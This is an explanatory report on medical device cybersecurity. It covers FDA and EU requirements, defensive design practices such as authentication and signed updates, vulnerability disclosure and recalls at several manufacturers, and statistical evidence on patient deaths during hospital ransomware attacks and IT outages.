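The FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. The table separates the legal duties from the FDA's advice on how to meet them.

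| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them, with procedures for disclosure | Named staff, listed sources of information and periodic security tests |
| Updates | Regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and updates as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks | Records of how long each repair takes to develop and to reach devices in use |
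| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | A list of software components, given to the FDA | A machine-readable list that hospitals can also use |
| Design | Processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security | Threat modelling, authentication, signed updates and security testing |

An uncontrolled risk is one that existing protections do not reduce to an acceptable level. For less urgent vulnerabilities, the manufacturer proposes and justifies its own update cycle. A surgical robot would normally need a shorter cycle than a networked thermometer, but the FDA warns that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach more dangerous equipment.

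Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers to make updates available, but it does not require anyone to install them. Manufacturers must also give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM), though sharing it with hospitals is only a recommendation.

Older devices are a larger gap. The law does not cover applications submitted before 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. If the manufacturer later makes a change that needs FDA review, the law applies to the new application. A manufacturer that never makes such a change may therefore never have to submit an SBOM for the device.

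The FDA can enforce the rules before and after a sale. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat, and the FDA would probably refuse clearance if the manufacturer could not supply adequate evidence. Failing to maintain the required security processes or make updates available is a prohibited act. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) adds that a manufacturer that misrepresents its compliance to the government could also face action under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

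The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also sets security duties for manufacturers. They must take information security into account when developing software and specify the minimum security measures a device needs, including protection against unauthorised access. An EU advisory group explains these duties in non-binding guidance, MDCG 2019-16. *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (Chen, 2026) covers the duties alongside the US rules.

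### Planning for an attacker

Threat modelling is a structured search for ways someone could interfere with a device or anything connected to it. For an infusion pump, the manufacturer would draw a diagram of the pump, its server, the patient record system, the source of its software updates and the connections between them. For each connection, the manufacturer would work out what could happen if someone read, changed, blocked or repeated the messages, and choose a protection.

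The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary already controls the hospital network. A pump designed on that assumption has to check the messages it receives, even if the hospital has a good firewall. The FDA also asks for a separate analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once. If every bedside monitor on a network restarted together, a ward would not have enough staff to watch all the patients directly.

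Past accident rates help little in this analysis. The injury rate for the Alaris pump, for example, depended on how often ordinary use triggered its faults, but a person who knows how to trigger a fault can do so repeatedly. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of calculating the probability from past incidents.

### Checking where a message came from

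Authentication establishes who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Many devices also add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, to detect errors caused by electrical noise. Noise is unlikely to change the message and the checksum so that they still match. But someone who deliberately changes the message can calculate a new checksum, so the FDA advises manufacturers not to rely on checksums for security.

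The sender needs a secret key to calculate a cryptographic authentication code, so someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for an altered message. The key has to stay secret, and the FDA recommends designs in which breaking into one device does not reveal the keys used by other devices.

An attacker could still record a genuine message and send it again. To guard against this, the sender can include a number that the device accepts only once. A pump would then reject the second copy. It could still accept a delayed request like those on the Alaris, because it would not have accepted that request's number before.

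Even a genuine message can contain a wrong value. The FDA recommends that devices check that incoming values are within safe limits, and require a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before carrying out an especially dangerous command.

Authentication can also create hazards. If a pump stopped a running infusion whenever it could not verify its server, a network fault could deprive a patient of a critical drug. The FDA asks manufacturers to decide how a device will respond when authentication fails, and to check that security measures do not introduce new safety risks. For a pump, a sensible response would be to reject the unverified command and continue the current infusion.

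### Signed updates and security tests

A manufacturer signs an update by using a private key to calculate a code from the file. The device checks this signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If somebody has changed the file, the check fails and the device does not install it. The FDA also recommends blocking unauthorised returns to older versions, since an older file may have a valid signature but contain a vulnerability that the manufacturer has since fixed.

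A signature proves where software came from but does not show that it is safe. A signature check would have accepted the 2021 bellavista update that could stop ventilation, because the update came from the manufacturer.

Ordinary tests mainly check that a device does what its specification requires. Security testers also try things that a normal user would not. In fuzz testing, they send many malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether the program crashes or malfunctions. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the device as an attacker would. Testers also use tools that search the program for known vulnerabilities and for passwords written into its code.

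Testers may find no vulnerabilities in a device because it is secure, or because they had too little time or access to too few of its connections. The FDA therefore asks for penetration test reports that give the test's scope, duration, methods and results, along with the testers' expertise and independence from the developers. It suggests repeating tests after the device goes on sale, for example every year.

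### Finding a flawed component

Much of the software in a medical device comes from other companies or from open-source projects, so one flawed component can affect products from many manufacturers. In December 2021 the FDA warned of a vulnerability in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record events. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists versions 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1 as affected.

A hospital with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each of its devices could search for Log4j and check which versions fall within the affected range. A device with version 2.12 would need attention, while one with version 2.17 would be outside that range. Without SBOMs, staff would have to ask each manufacturer and wait for a reply.

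The search works only if the lists use consistent names. One manufacturer may write "Log4j" and another "Apache Logging", and a computer may not recognise them as the same component. Specialists call this problem data normalisation, and the FDA's page lists two papers on it by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The more recent one appeared in April 2026.

A device may not be vulnerable even when a component in its software bill of materials (SBOM) matches a known vulnerability, because the device may never use the flawed part of that component. Usually only the manufacturer can determine whether it does. A device with no matches may still be insecure because of mistakes in the manufacturer's own code, which an SBOM does not reveal.

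For each software component, the FDA also asks manufacturers to report whether the supplier still maintains it and when support will end. If a ventilator is expected to last ten years but the supplier of its operating system will stop issuing fixes after four, the manufacturer needs a plan for the remaining six years.

### From a private report to a repair

Researchers who find a vulnerability can report it privately to the manufacturer or to a government body such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In coordinated disclosure, the manufacturer confirms the problem, works out which devices it affects and how it could harm patients, and prepares a fix or a temporary safeguard. The manufacturer and the authorities then publish an advisory so that hospitals can act.

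The infusion pump maker Fresenius Kabi had new software for its Agilia Connect system by the time the FDA relayed a CISA advisory in December 2021. About 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes, and hospitals with those pumps had to rely on CISA's temporary measures until they received replacements.

In other cases the public learned of the problem first. The FDA learned of vulnerabilities in Hospira infusion pumps in 2015 after an independent researcher released information about them. In July of that year, Hospira and a researcher confirmed that someone could access another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, through a hospital's network.

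Publishing a weakness before a repair exists gives attackers information, but it also lets hospitals protect themselves and puts pressure on the manufacturer. Secrecy becomes harder to justify over time because other people may find the same weakness. An agreed publication date is a reasonable compromise, provided hospitals can act on the advisory. If the only protection is to disconnect a device that patients need, a short delay may be safer.

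### Abbott's pacemaker update

In 2016 an independent research firm found vulnerabilities in implanted heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later acquired. The FDA issued a notice in January 2017, after the firm published its findings. Abbott released new firmware for the pacemakers on 29 August, almost eight months later.

A failed update could leave a pacemaker with the wrong settings or stop it working. The risk can be very small for each patient and still add up to several failures across a country. In a hypothetical country where 300,000 people have pacemakers, an update that disables one device in 50,000 would be expected to disable six.

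If a pacemaker disabled by the update and a successful attack were equally harmful, updating would be safer only if the chance of such an attack on an unrepaired device was greater than 1 in 50,000. The absence of known attacks does not show that the chance is lower, because attackers can learn from a published weakness, which makes the rate before publication a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Seeing no attacks among 300,000 devices would suggest a rate below about 1 in 100,000 over the same period, and so favour leaving the pacemakers alone, if attacks happened at random, like equipment faults.

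The two harms also differ in severity. A clinic can have emergency pacing equipment ready during an update, but an attack could happen when no help is nearby. The balance of risks varies between patients because some depend on their pacemaker far more than others.

In April 2018 Abbott released firmware for other implanted heart devices that addressed both security vulnerabilities and batteries that ran down too early. Because one update covered both problems, patients had to accept the risk of updating only once.

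### Contec: a repair that removed the network

The Contec CMS8000 is a patient monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. On 30 January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned that an unauthorised person could control it remotely. Its software also contained a backdoor, a hidden way to bypass normal access controls. According to the American Hospital Association (2025), the monitor collected personal and health information when connected to the internet. *Contec CMS8000 vulnerability communication* (Wirth, 2025) notes that an anonymous researcher had reported the vulnerabilities.

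The danger to patients is indirect. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) explains that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to the vital signs it displays. CISA found the backdoor in every firmware version it analysed. It also warned that other companies sell the monitor under their own names, so a hospital that searched its inventory only for "Contec" could miss some of these monitors.

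Contec released a software patch about five months later. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the patch removes all networking from the monitor, so vital signs are visible only to someone beside the patient. The FDA told patients and healthcare providers not to install the patch themselves because the work requires specialised expertise.

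Disconnecting a patient monitor from the network is an effective way to prevent remote control. The monitor may still be almost as useful for a patient at home with a carer in the room, but a ward where one nurse watches several patients from a central screen would need different monitors or more staff.

In May 2026 the US senator Tom Cotton asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before section 524B took effect. Cotton (2026) argued that the Contec backdoor gave hostile Chinese actors an opportunity to manipulate what the monitor displayed. This does not show that anyone did so, and the FDA knew of no incidents when it issued its warning. Cotton is right that the 2023 rules left out older devices. However, Abbott, Fresenius Kabi and Hospira are not Chinese companies, so a review of only Chinese-made devices would miss many devices with similar problems.

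### Baxter's withdrawal of the Life2000

Baxter decided to permanently remove the Life2000, a vulnerable ventilator that provides breathing support for adults in hospitals, other institutions and at home. The company's internal testing showed that a person with physical access to an unattended machine might be able to change its treatment settings or read its data. The FDA's *Recall Alert* warns that the ventilator could then fail to deliver air as intended. As of 10 April 2025, Baxter had reported no serious injuries or deaths associated with the problem.

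An attack on many patients at once is much less likely if it requires physical access to the devices. A person standing next to a ventilator could still change a setting or switch the machine off. Changing a setting could be more dangerous, because it might go unnoticed for hours, while a carer would probably notice that the machine had stopped.

The FDA classified the Life2000 ventilator recall as Class I but the Contec monitor recall as only Class II, even though an attacker could reach the monitor over a network. This is probably because a ventilator failure can kill a patient directly, while a false reading does harm through the decisions people base on it.

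Baxter told home patients to arrange another treatment with their healthcare provider and a new supplier before returning the machine. The FDA's summary advice was simply "Stop using Life2000 ventilators." A patient who followed it literally without a replacement could be in more danger than one who kept using the vulnerable ventilator.

In the meantime, patients were to keep the ventilator under their control and ask Baxter to check it if they suspected that a stranger had accessed it. Baxter continued to replace faulty battery chargers, but it would not update the machines to fix an earlier problem with a low-gas-pressure alarm. Patients waiting for a replacement therefore had a ventilator with two unrepaired problems. The FDA did not explain in its notice why Baxter withdrew the machine instead of repairing it.

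### The IntelePACS recall

IntelePACS, made by Intelerad Medical Systems, stores and displays medical images. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November that the FDA had classified a recall of the software as Class II. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete studies and lock out legitimate users.

A missing scan delays treatment, but staff will know it is missing. A scan in the wrong patient's record could lead a surgeon to operate using someone else's anatomy as a guide. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches, and they could continue imaging. Yesil calls the vulnerability an immediate threat but reports no case of anyone exploiting it.

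GE HealthCare has also issued Class II recalls of imaging products over security flaws. One involved image-viewing software that could expose login details on a workstation, according to Radiology Business' *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers*. In another, involving a server used with some of its CT scanners, GE told customers they could keep using the systems if they followed good security practice, according to Radiology Business' *GE HealthCare recalls certain CT systems due to 'security vulnerability'*. For most hospitals, tightening access controls for a few weeks would do less harm than losing a scanner for that long.

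### Demonstrated weaknesses and documented injuries

The FDA's list of security alerts runs from 2013 to the Contec warning of January 2025 and includes insulin pumps, pacemakers and infusion pumps. The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents in any of these cases, and of no device in clinical use that anyone has deliberately targeted.

This is good evidence that attacks on individual patients through these devices have been rare or absent. The evidence is weaker than it would be for a mechanical fault, because an altered dose can look like a nurse's mistake or a sudden decline in the patient's condition. Investigators can tell the difference only if the device recorded who connected to it and what changed. The FDA now recommends such records, but many older devices may not keep them.

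Manufacturers confirmed the vulnerabilities in the Symbiq pump and Abbott's pacemakers, and Baxter found the ones in its own products. A manufacturer does not need to wait for an injury before fixing a weakness that could stop a ventilator, but it should not imply that the weakness has already hurt patients.

### Why patching takes longer than on office computers

A ventilator is harder to update than an office computer because it may be in use all night, when an office computer can install an update and restart. A failed update is also more dangerous on a ventilator, since it could leave the next patient without breathing support, whereas an office worker would lose a morning's work.

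The manufacturer has to test a patch for its effects on treatment as well as security, often on several hardware models and software versions. If the vulnerability is in a purchased component, the manufacturer may have to wait for the supplier to fix it. The FDA advises companies to keep the tools they used to build and test the original product, because even a small repair can become a major project without them. Some changes, such as a new encryption method or update process, may need FDA review.

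Installing a patch can take longer than developing it. Someone has to find each device, wait until no patient needs it, install the patch and check that it works. Pumps move between wards, and some spend months in cupboards. BD proposed updating about two million Alaris pumps over three and a half years, which would have required nearly 1,600 updates a day, including weekends. Hospitals may have to separate a device from the rest of the network until they can patch or replace it.

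The FDA asks manufacturers to measure separately how long they take to release a patch after discovering a vulnerability and how long it takes to install the patch on devices in use. The distinction is useful because more programmers may speed up the release, but faster installation requires technicians, spare devices and better inventories.

### Flaws that AI systems find

AI systems are making vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit, which puts more pressure on this slow process. Medcrypt's *From QMSR to the EU CRA* describes this as one of the main changes for device manufacturers in the first half of 2026. Medcrypt sells security products to these manufacturers, so it stands to gain from their concern. Medcrypt also reports that in the same period the FDA issued its first publicly visible warning letter explicitly citing a failure to handle a cybersecurity vulnerability.

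Manufacturers can also use AI to find flaws, and it helps them most before a device goes on sale, when they can correct a flaw without visiting hospitals. For older devices, faster discovery may produce more work than a company can handle. For example, a manufacturer that can repair and test three vulnerabilities a month can keep up if it learns of two. If AI tools double discoveries to four, the backlog grows by one a month and reaches twelve after a year.

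Combining several fixes into one update would reduce testing and the number of installations, but it would leave the first vulnerability in each batch open while the company fixed the others. Section 524B limits this strategy by requiring an update as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

The FDA revised its cybersecurity guidance in February 2026 mainly to bring it into line with new quality-system rules (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). The revision was not a response to AI-assisted discovery of flaws. The guidance applies the same security objectives to devices that contain AI as to others, and its main text sets no separate timetable for flaws that AI systems find. In April, MITRE published *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper on how to analyse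 device security as technology changes, and the FDA added it to its list of resources.

The FDA already recommends that manufacturers expect a weakness to become easier to exploit over a device's life, especially if a tester has already exploited it. AI could shorten the time a manufacturer has before an attacker finds the same weakness. A company that judged a vulnerability too difficult to exploit in 2023 would therefore need to assess it again, even if the device hasn't changed since.

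## What happens to patients when hospital systems go down

An attacker can harm a patient who depends on a ventilator or pump without reaching the device itself. The FDA knows of no injury from the device vulnerabilities in its alerts, but there is good evidence that more patients die in hospital when ransomware shuts down the computer systems around those devices. Ransomware is malicious software that makes files or computers unusable until the victim pays. Hospitals can also lose these systems through a faulty update or an attack on a supplier.

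### Working devices, missing information

A pump can work correctly and still give the wrong dose if staff lack the information they need to adjust it. Suppose a patient is receiving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 1,500 units an hour. Too much heparin can cause bleeding, so the laboratory regularly measures how quickly the patient's blood clots, and the latest result means the rate should fall to 1,250. The result would normally reach the ward in one hour, but the laboratory's computers are down, so a porter brings it on paper after five hours. In the extra four hours the pump delivers 1,000 units too many, and no alarm sounds because the pump is running at the rate staff set.

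When the patient record is unavailable, a nurse may not know about an allergy or when a colleague gave the last dose. Without auto-programming, nurses have to type every infusion rate by hand. If the central monitoring screen is blank, bedside monitors still sound their alarms, but somebody has to be close enough to hear them.

In 2019 a cyberattack locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days, and staff could not monitor fetal heartbeats, according to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*. A lawsuit alleged that without this information, staff missed signs of a baby's distress during delivery, when a caesarean section could have prevented severe brain damage. The baby died nine months later. This appears to be the first lawsuit to link a cyberattack to an infant's death, which ended in a settlement with no public court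 finding on the cause.

Manual work is also slower, and patients keep arriving. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an early draft of research on ransomware by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites press reports of a 2022 attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health. Emergency nurses at one of its hospitals in Washington state reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could look after.

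Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, found 132 distinct harms to patients in 59 published studies from 13 countries and another 184 in Reddit posts. They identified two groups of patients at particular risk. People with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury need treatment without delay. Others, such as people with cancer or diabetes, depend heavily on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly without them.

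The Reddit posts describe problems that rarely appear in journals, including electronic door locks that kept staff from reaching patients who needed life-saving treatment. Clinicians on the research team checked that the posts were relevant but could not verify each story. The catalogue also includes disruptions the team judged a risk to patients, even if no one was hurt. It is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it can't show how often patients are harmed.

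### Counting deaths during ransomware attacks

The best estimate of how often they do comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the finished version of the American research. *Hacked to Pieces?* linked a database of ransomware attacks to the claims hospitals send to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The draft covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

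The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In that first week, according to the draft, ambulance arrivals fell by 26 per cent and Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 per cent. Imaging revenue probably fell in part because staff could not use the systems that take or display scans.

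A simple count of deaths before and during an attack would be misleading, because a hospital that diverts ambulances changes which patients it treats. The researchers therefore concentrated on people who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients tend to be sicker than average, since long stays are more likely than short ones to include any particular day. To allow for this, the study compares two differences:

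effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A is the death rate at attacked hospitals and C the rate at comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 means patients in hospital on the day of the attack, and 0 means patients whose stay ended in the five weeks before it. Suppose the comparison hospitals' rates are 6.1 per cent for the first group and 3.3 per cent for the second, a gap of 2.8 points that ransomware did not cause. If the rates at the attacked hospitals are 7.4 and 3.3 per cent, the gap there is 4.1 points. The estimated effect of the attack is the difference between the gaps, 1.3 points.

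Neprash and her colleagues compared attacked hospitals with two other sets of hospitals. The first set were similar hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's referral region, so few diverted patients would reach them. The second set were hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later. Using later victims for comparison addresses the objection that attackers choose unusually weak hospitals.

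The appendix by Neprash and colleagues gives the estimates and their standard errors, from which the confidence intervals below follow.

| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate | Rise in deaths | 95% confidence interval | Rise without the two largest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 points | 0.4 to 2.1 points | 1.15 points (0.0 to 2.3) |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 points | 0.5 to 2.3 points | 1.26 points (0.1 to 2.4) |

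Dividing each rise by the average death rate gives the 34 and 38 per cent that the abstract reports. In absolute terms, the attacks led to about one extra death in hospital for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients already there when an attack began. The intervals are wide, so the true figure could be as low as one in 240 or as high as one in 44.

The relative figures probably overstate the increase for the patients concerned. They use the average death rate of 3.74 per cent, which covers everyone in the sample, including the majority who had left hospital before the attack. Even at the comparison hospitals, patients who were in hospital on the day had a death rate about 2 to 3 percentage points higher than the others, before adjustment for severity of illness. Their normal death rate was therefore probably between 5 and 6.5 per cent, which would make the relative rise about a fifth to a quarter.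 The absolute rise is the same with either baseline.

### Other explanations for the deaths

A change in the mix of patients is unlikely to explain the result, because the hospital had admitted these people before anyone knew of the attack. Adjusting for their age, sex, race and chronic illnesses barely changes the estimate, which stays between 1.18 and 1.21 points in comparisons with similar hospitals in the same state. It rises to 1.27 points when the researchers also adjust for the type of admission and the intensity of treatment. The mix of new admissions did change somewhat, so results for patients who arrived during an attack warrant more caution.

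Attackers might also strike when a hospital is already struggling. The researchers tested whether admissions, revenue, death rates or other characteristics in one week predicted an attack in the next, and found no clear pattern. COVID-19 is harder to rule out, because many of the attacks were in 2020 and 2021. Comparing hospitals over the same weeks removes the general effect of the pandemic, but not the effect of a local outbreak that coincided with an attack.

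The two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack system, each hit many hospitals at once. Leaving them out reduces the estimates only slightly, but the confidence interval for the within-state comparison then barely includes zero, so the evidence from the smaller attacks alone is weaker.

A more serious doubt arises because the draft by McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of the end of a hospital stay, a measure that would normally include deaths in hospital. Attacks may have brought some deaths forward by a few weeks. Hospitals without working computers may also have been slower to send dying patients home or to a hospice, so more of them died on the ward. Or the 30-day figure, which includes many more deaths from unrelated causes, may have varied too much to show a real increase. The researchers later revised their estimates of deaths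 in hospital upwards, so the draft's 30-day result may also be out of date.

Ransomware attacks probably kill some patients who would otherwise have left hospital alive. The draft found a larger effect in the 31 attacks for which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths. It is much less certain how much longer these patients would have lived. The study excludes children and most younger adults, and Medicare claims do not record which missing system, if any, contributed to a death.

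### Neighbouring hospitals

When a hospital diverts ambulances, other hospitals have to take the patients. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association's summary of *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) cites a 15 per cent rise in emergency visits near an attack on four facilities.

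Neprash and her colleagues found no clear increase in deaths among patients already in nearby hospitals. They estimated a rise of 0.13 percentage points at hospitals in the same referral region, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. An effect as large as the one at the attacked hospitals is therefore very unlikely, but a smaller increase of up to four deaths per thousand patients remains possible. Patients already in hospital beds are also less exposed to emergency department crowding than people who have not yet been admitted, such as a stroke patient who loses time in a diverted ambulance.

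*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the closest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther away for rural hospitals under attack than for urban ones. At that ratio, a diversion that adds 10 minutes to an ambulance trip in a city could add 40 to 70 minutes in a rural area. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that University of Minnesota researchers have begun a federally funded study of the long-term effects on rural hospitals and on those that serve many poor patients.

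### WannaCry, 2017

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through computers in many countries, including those of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its creators had not specifically targeted hospitals. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts the number of infected hospitals at 50, while a study of neighbouring emergency departments puts it at more than 80. Hospitals diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care. The perfusion article puts cancelled appointments at almost 20,000.

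*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a normal baseline. Total activity did not change significantly across all NHS trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals, but total admissions at the infected hospitals fell by about 6 per cent a day. The disruption was not visible in the national figure because most trusts were unaffected and some may have taken patients from the affected ones.

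A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that trusts affected by WannaCry had a standardised mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. The attack is not a plausible explanation. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, 7 points is 7 per cent more deaths over a whole year. One week of disruption could produce that increase only if deaths that week rose to almost five times their normal level, and someone would surely have noticed. The infected trusts probably already differed from the others in ways that the analysis did not capture. For example, a hospital short of money might have both old computers and a high death rate.

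### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

Hospitals can lose their systems without being attacked. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to security software used by hospitals, crashing Windows computers around the world. Some hospitals reported little or no effect, while others had to delay procedures, divert patients or cancel care, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). Failures at local emergency call centres affected some hospitals indirectly. Staff had to restore many systems by hand.

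Researchers at the University of California San Diego later estimated the extent of the disruption in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They sent requests at regular intervals to hospitals' publicly accessible internet services and recorded which ones stopped responding. They also checked connections using FHIR, a newer HL7 standard for exchanging patient records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. They detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, or 34 per cent, the trade publication DHInsights reported. The researchers linked 239 of the 1,098 affected services, more than a fifth, to direct patient care.

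This method can cover thousands of hospitals without relying on them to report problems. But it detects only whether a service responds, and the consequences of a failure to respond vary widely between hospitals. Suppose a server for viewing scans fails for four hours overnight at two hospitals. At one, nobody needs an urgent scan, while at the other a stroke patient is waiting for a doctor to read one. The data would show one affected service at each hospital.

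The scan also cannot detect most of what is inside a hospital's network. If every computer on the wards has crashed but the public server still responds, the hospital appears unaffected. But a few of the 759 hospitals may have had an unrelated fault or planned maintenance that day. The number of hospitals where care suffered could therefore be higher or lower than 759.

Researchers could start with the scan data to measure harm. They could compare death rates at the 759 hospitals with those at the other 1,473 before and after 19 July, much as Neprash and her colleagues did for ransomware. Any disruption the scans missed among the 1,473 would make the two groups look more alike, so the comparison would tend to understate the harm.

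### Synnovis: a late blood test

National statistics can suggest that outages cause deaths, but finding out how requires examining an individual patient's care. One hospital did this after a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and general practices in south-east London. The attack on 3 June 2024 greatly reduced the number of tests it could process. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports that services were fully restored in December, about six months later. By contrast, patient numbers at the American hospitals recovered within three weeks.

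After a cyber attack on an NHS pathology provider, two NHS trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. One King's patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital's investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack (Digital Health News, *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*, 2025). The hospital did not name the other factors in its public statement, so outsiders cannot judge whether the patient would have survived with a prompt result.

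This is still stronger evidence about one death than any national average could provide, because the investigators could see when staff ordered the test, what they did while waiting for the result and when it arrived. The first official count of harm from the attack was a great underestimate. In November 2024 the local health authority had counted 119 cases, none of them severe. By January 2025 NHS data obtained by Bloomberg News included two severe cases, 11 moderate ones and more than 120 minor ones. News of the death followed in June, a year after the attack.

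Synnovis was a supplier to the hospitals, so the hospitals could not have kept its laboratories running by securing their own networks. They needed another way to get urgent tests done.

### Stryker: a dispute over whether a service failed

The American company Stryker makes hospital beds, surgical robots, implants and defibrillators. On 11 March 2026 a cyberattack wiped data from its internal computer systems. According to Whooley's *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026), Handala, a group with Iranian backing, claimed responsibility. Stryker told hospitals in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack had not affected any of its products and that all were still safe to use.

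One of those products is LIFENET, which sends a patient's electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from the ambulance to the hospital. If the tracing shows a severe heart attack, the hospital can prepare a treatment room before the patient arrives. On the day of the attack, Maryland's emergency medical agency told hospitals that the service was "non-functional in most parts of the state", according to a notice Lyngaas obtained for *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker*. The same day, an Illinois ambulance network sent a memo telling crews to stop sending tracings until further notice (McHenry Western Lake County EMS System, *LifeNet Software Down*, 2026). Crews were instead to describe the results by radio, alert the hospital to severe heart attacks and hand over a printout on arrival.

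Stryker told customers the next day that LIFENET was working normally and that some hospitals and software companies might have paused transmissions themselves. It later told Lyngaas that the service had "remained fully functional". The accounts may be compatible, because hospitals were deciding whether to disconnect Stryker's equipment as a precaution. If one did, an ambulance crew's tracings would no longer arrive there, even though Stryker's servers were running. However, the Illinois memo gives no cause, and neither side has published records of which transmissions failed.

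A patient with chest pain depends on how well the substitute works, whatever caused the failure. Maryland's agency said that patient care had not suffered because paramedics routinely describe their findings by radio. This is plausible for a clear heart attack that the paramedic recognises. But when the tracing is doubtful, a doctor who can see it may reach a different conclusion from one who only hears it described. The American Hospital Association (2026) knew of no direct disruption to US hospitals on 12 March but warned that this could change.

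The attack interrupted manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, which makes some implants to fit individual patients. Hospitals rescheduled some operations planned for the week of 16 March because these implants had not arrived. Stryker reported on 9 April that its factories and its ordering and distribution systems were fully working again.

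## How device failures are reported and investigated

The dispute over LIFENET is hard to settle without records of the transmissions. Investigations of ventilators and pumps often lack records too, because staff trying to save a patient can easily destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### From the bedside to the repair

When a device fails, staff attend to the patient first. If a ventilator stops, a nurse disconnects it and ventilates the patient by hand with a resuscitator bag while a colleague fetches another machine. If a pump delivers too much of a drug, someone stops it, clamps the tube and treats the overdose.

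Staff then take the device out of service and keep it as it was, along with the tubing and the syringe or drug bag, since a kinked tube or a wrongly mixed bag can look like a software fault. They write down the settings, the alarm message and the time. The hospital's equipment technicians copy the device's event log, which records key presses, alarms and changes of setting. Many logs overwrite their oldest entries when full, so a pump that goes straight to another ward may soon lose its record of the incident. Switching a device off can also erase its temporary memory, but staff may have to do so anyway, as with the Hamilton ventilators that had the 91-day fault.

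Technicians also need to compare the device's clock with a reliable one. Suppose a pump's log shows a rate change at 14:03, and the patient record shows a drop in blood pressure at 14:06. If the pump's clock is five minutes slow, the rate change happened at 14:08, so it cannot have caused the drop.

The hospital and the manufacturer need each other's evidence to investigate a failure. The hospital has the device, its log and the patient record. The manufacturer has the source code, the design records, complaints from other hospitals and often the only tool that can decode the log. A hospital that ships the device to the manufacturer gives up control of its best evidence, so it should copy the log first and ask for its own expert to attend the examination.

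Investigators next try to reproduce the failure, preferably on a second device with the same software version, settings and accessories, so that their tests do not alter the original. A failed attempt does not rule out a fault. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the Therac-25 fault, but a physicist later did. If investigators succeed, they still have to find out why no one caught the fault before it affected the patient. The alarm may have been too quiet, or the ward may have been short of staff.

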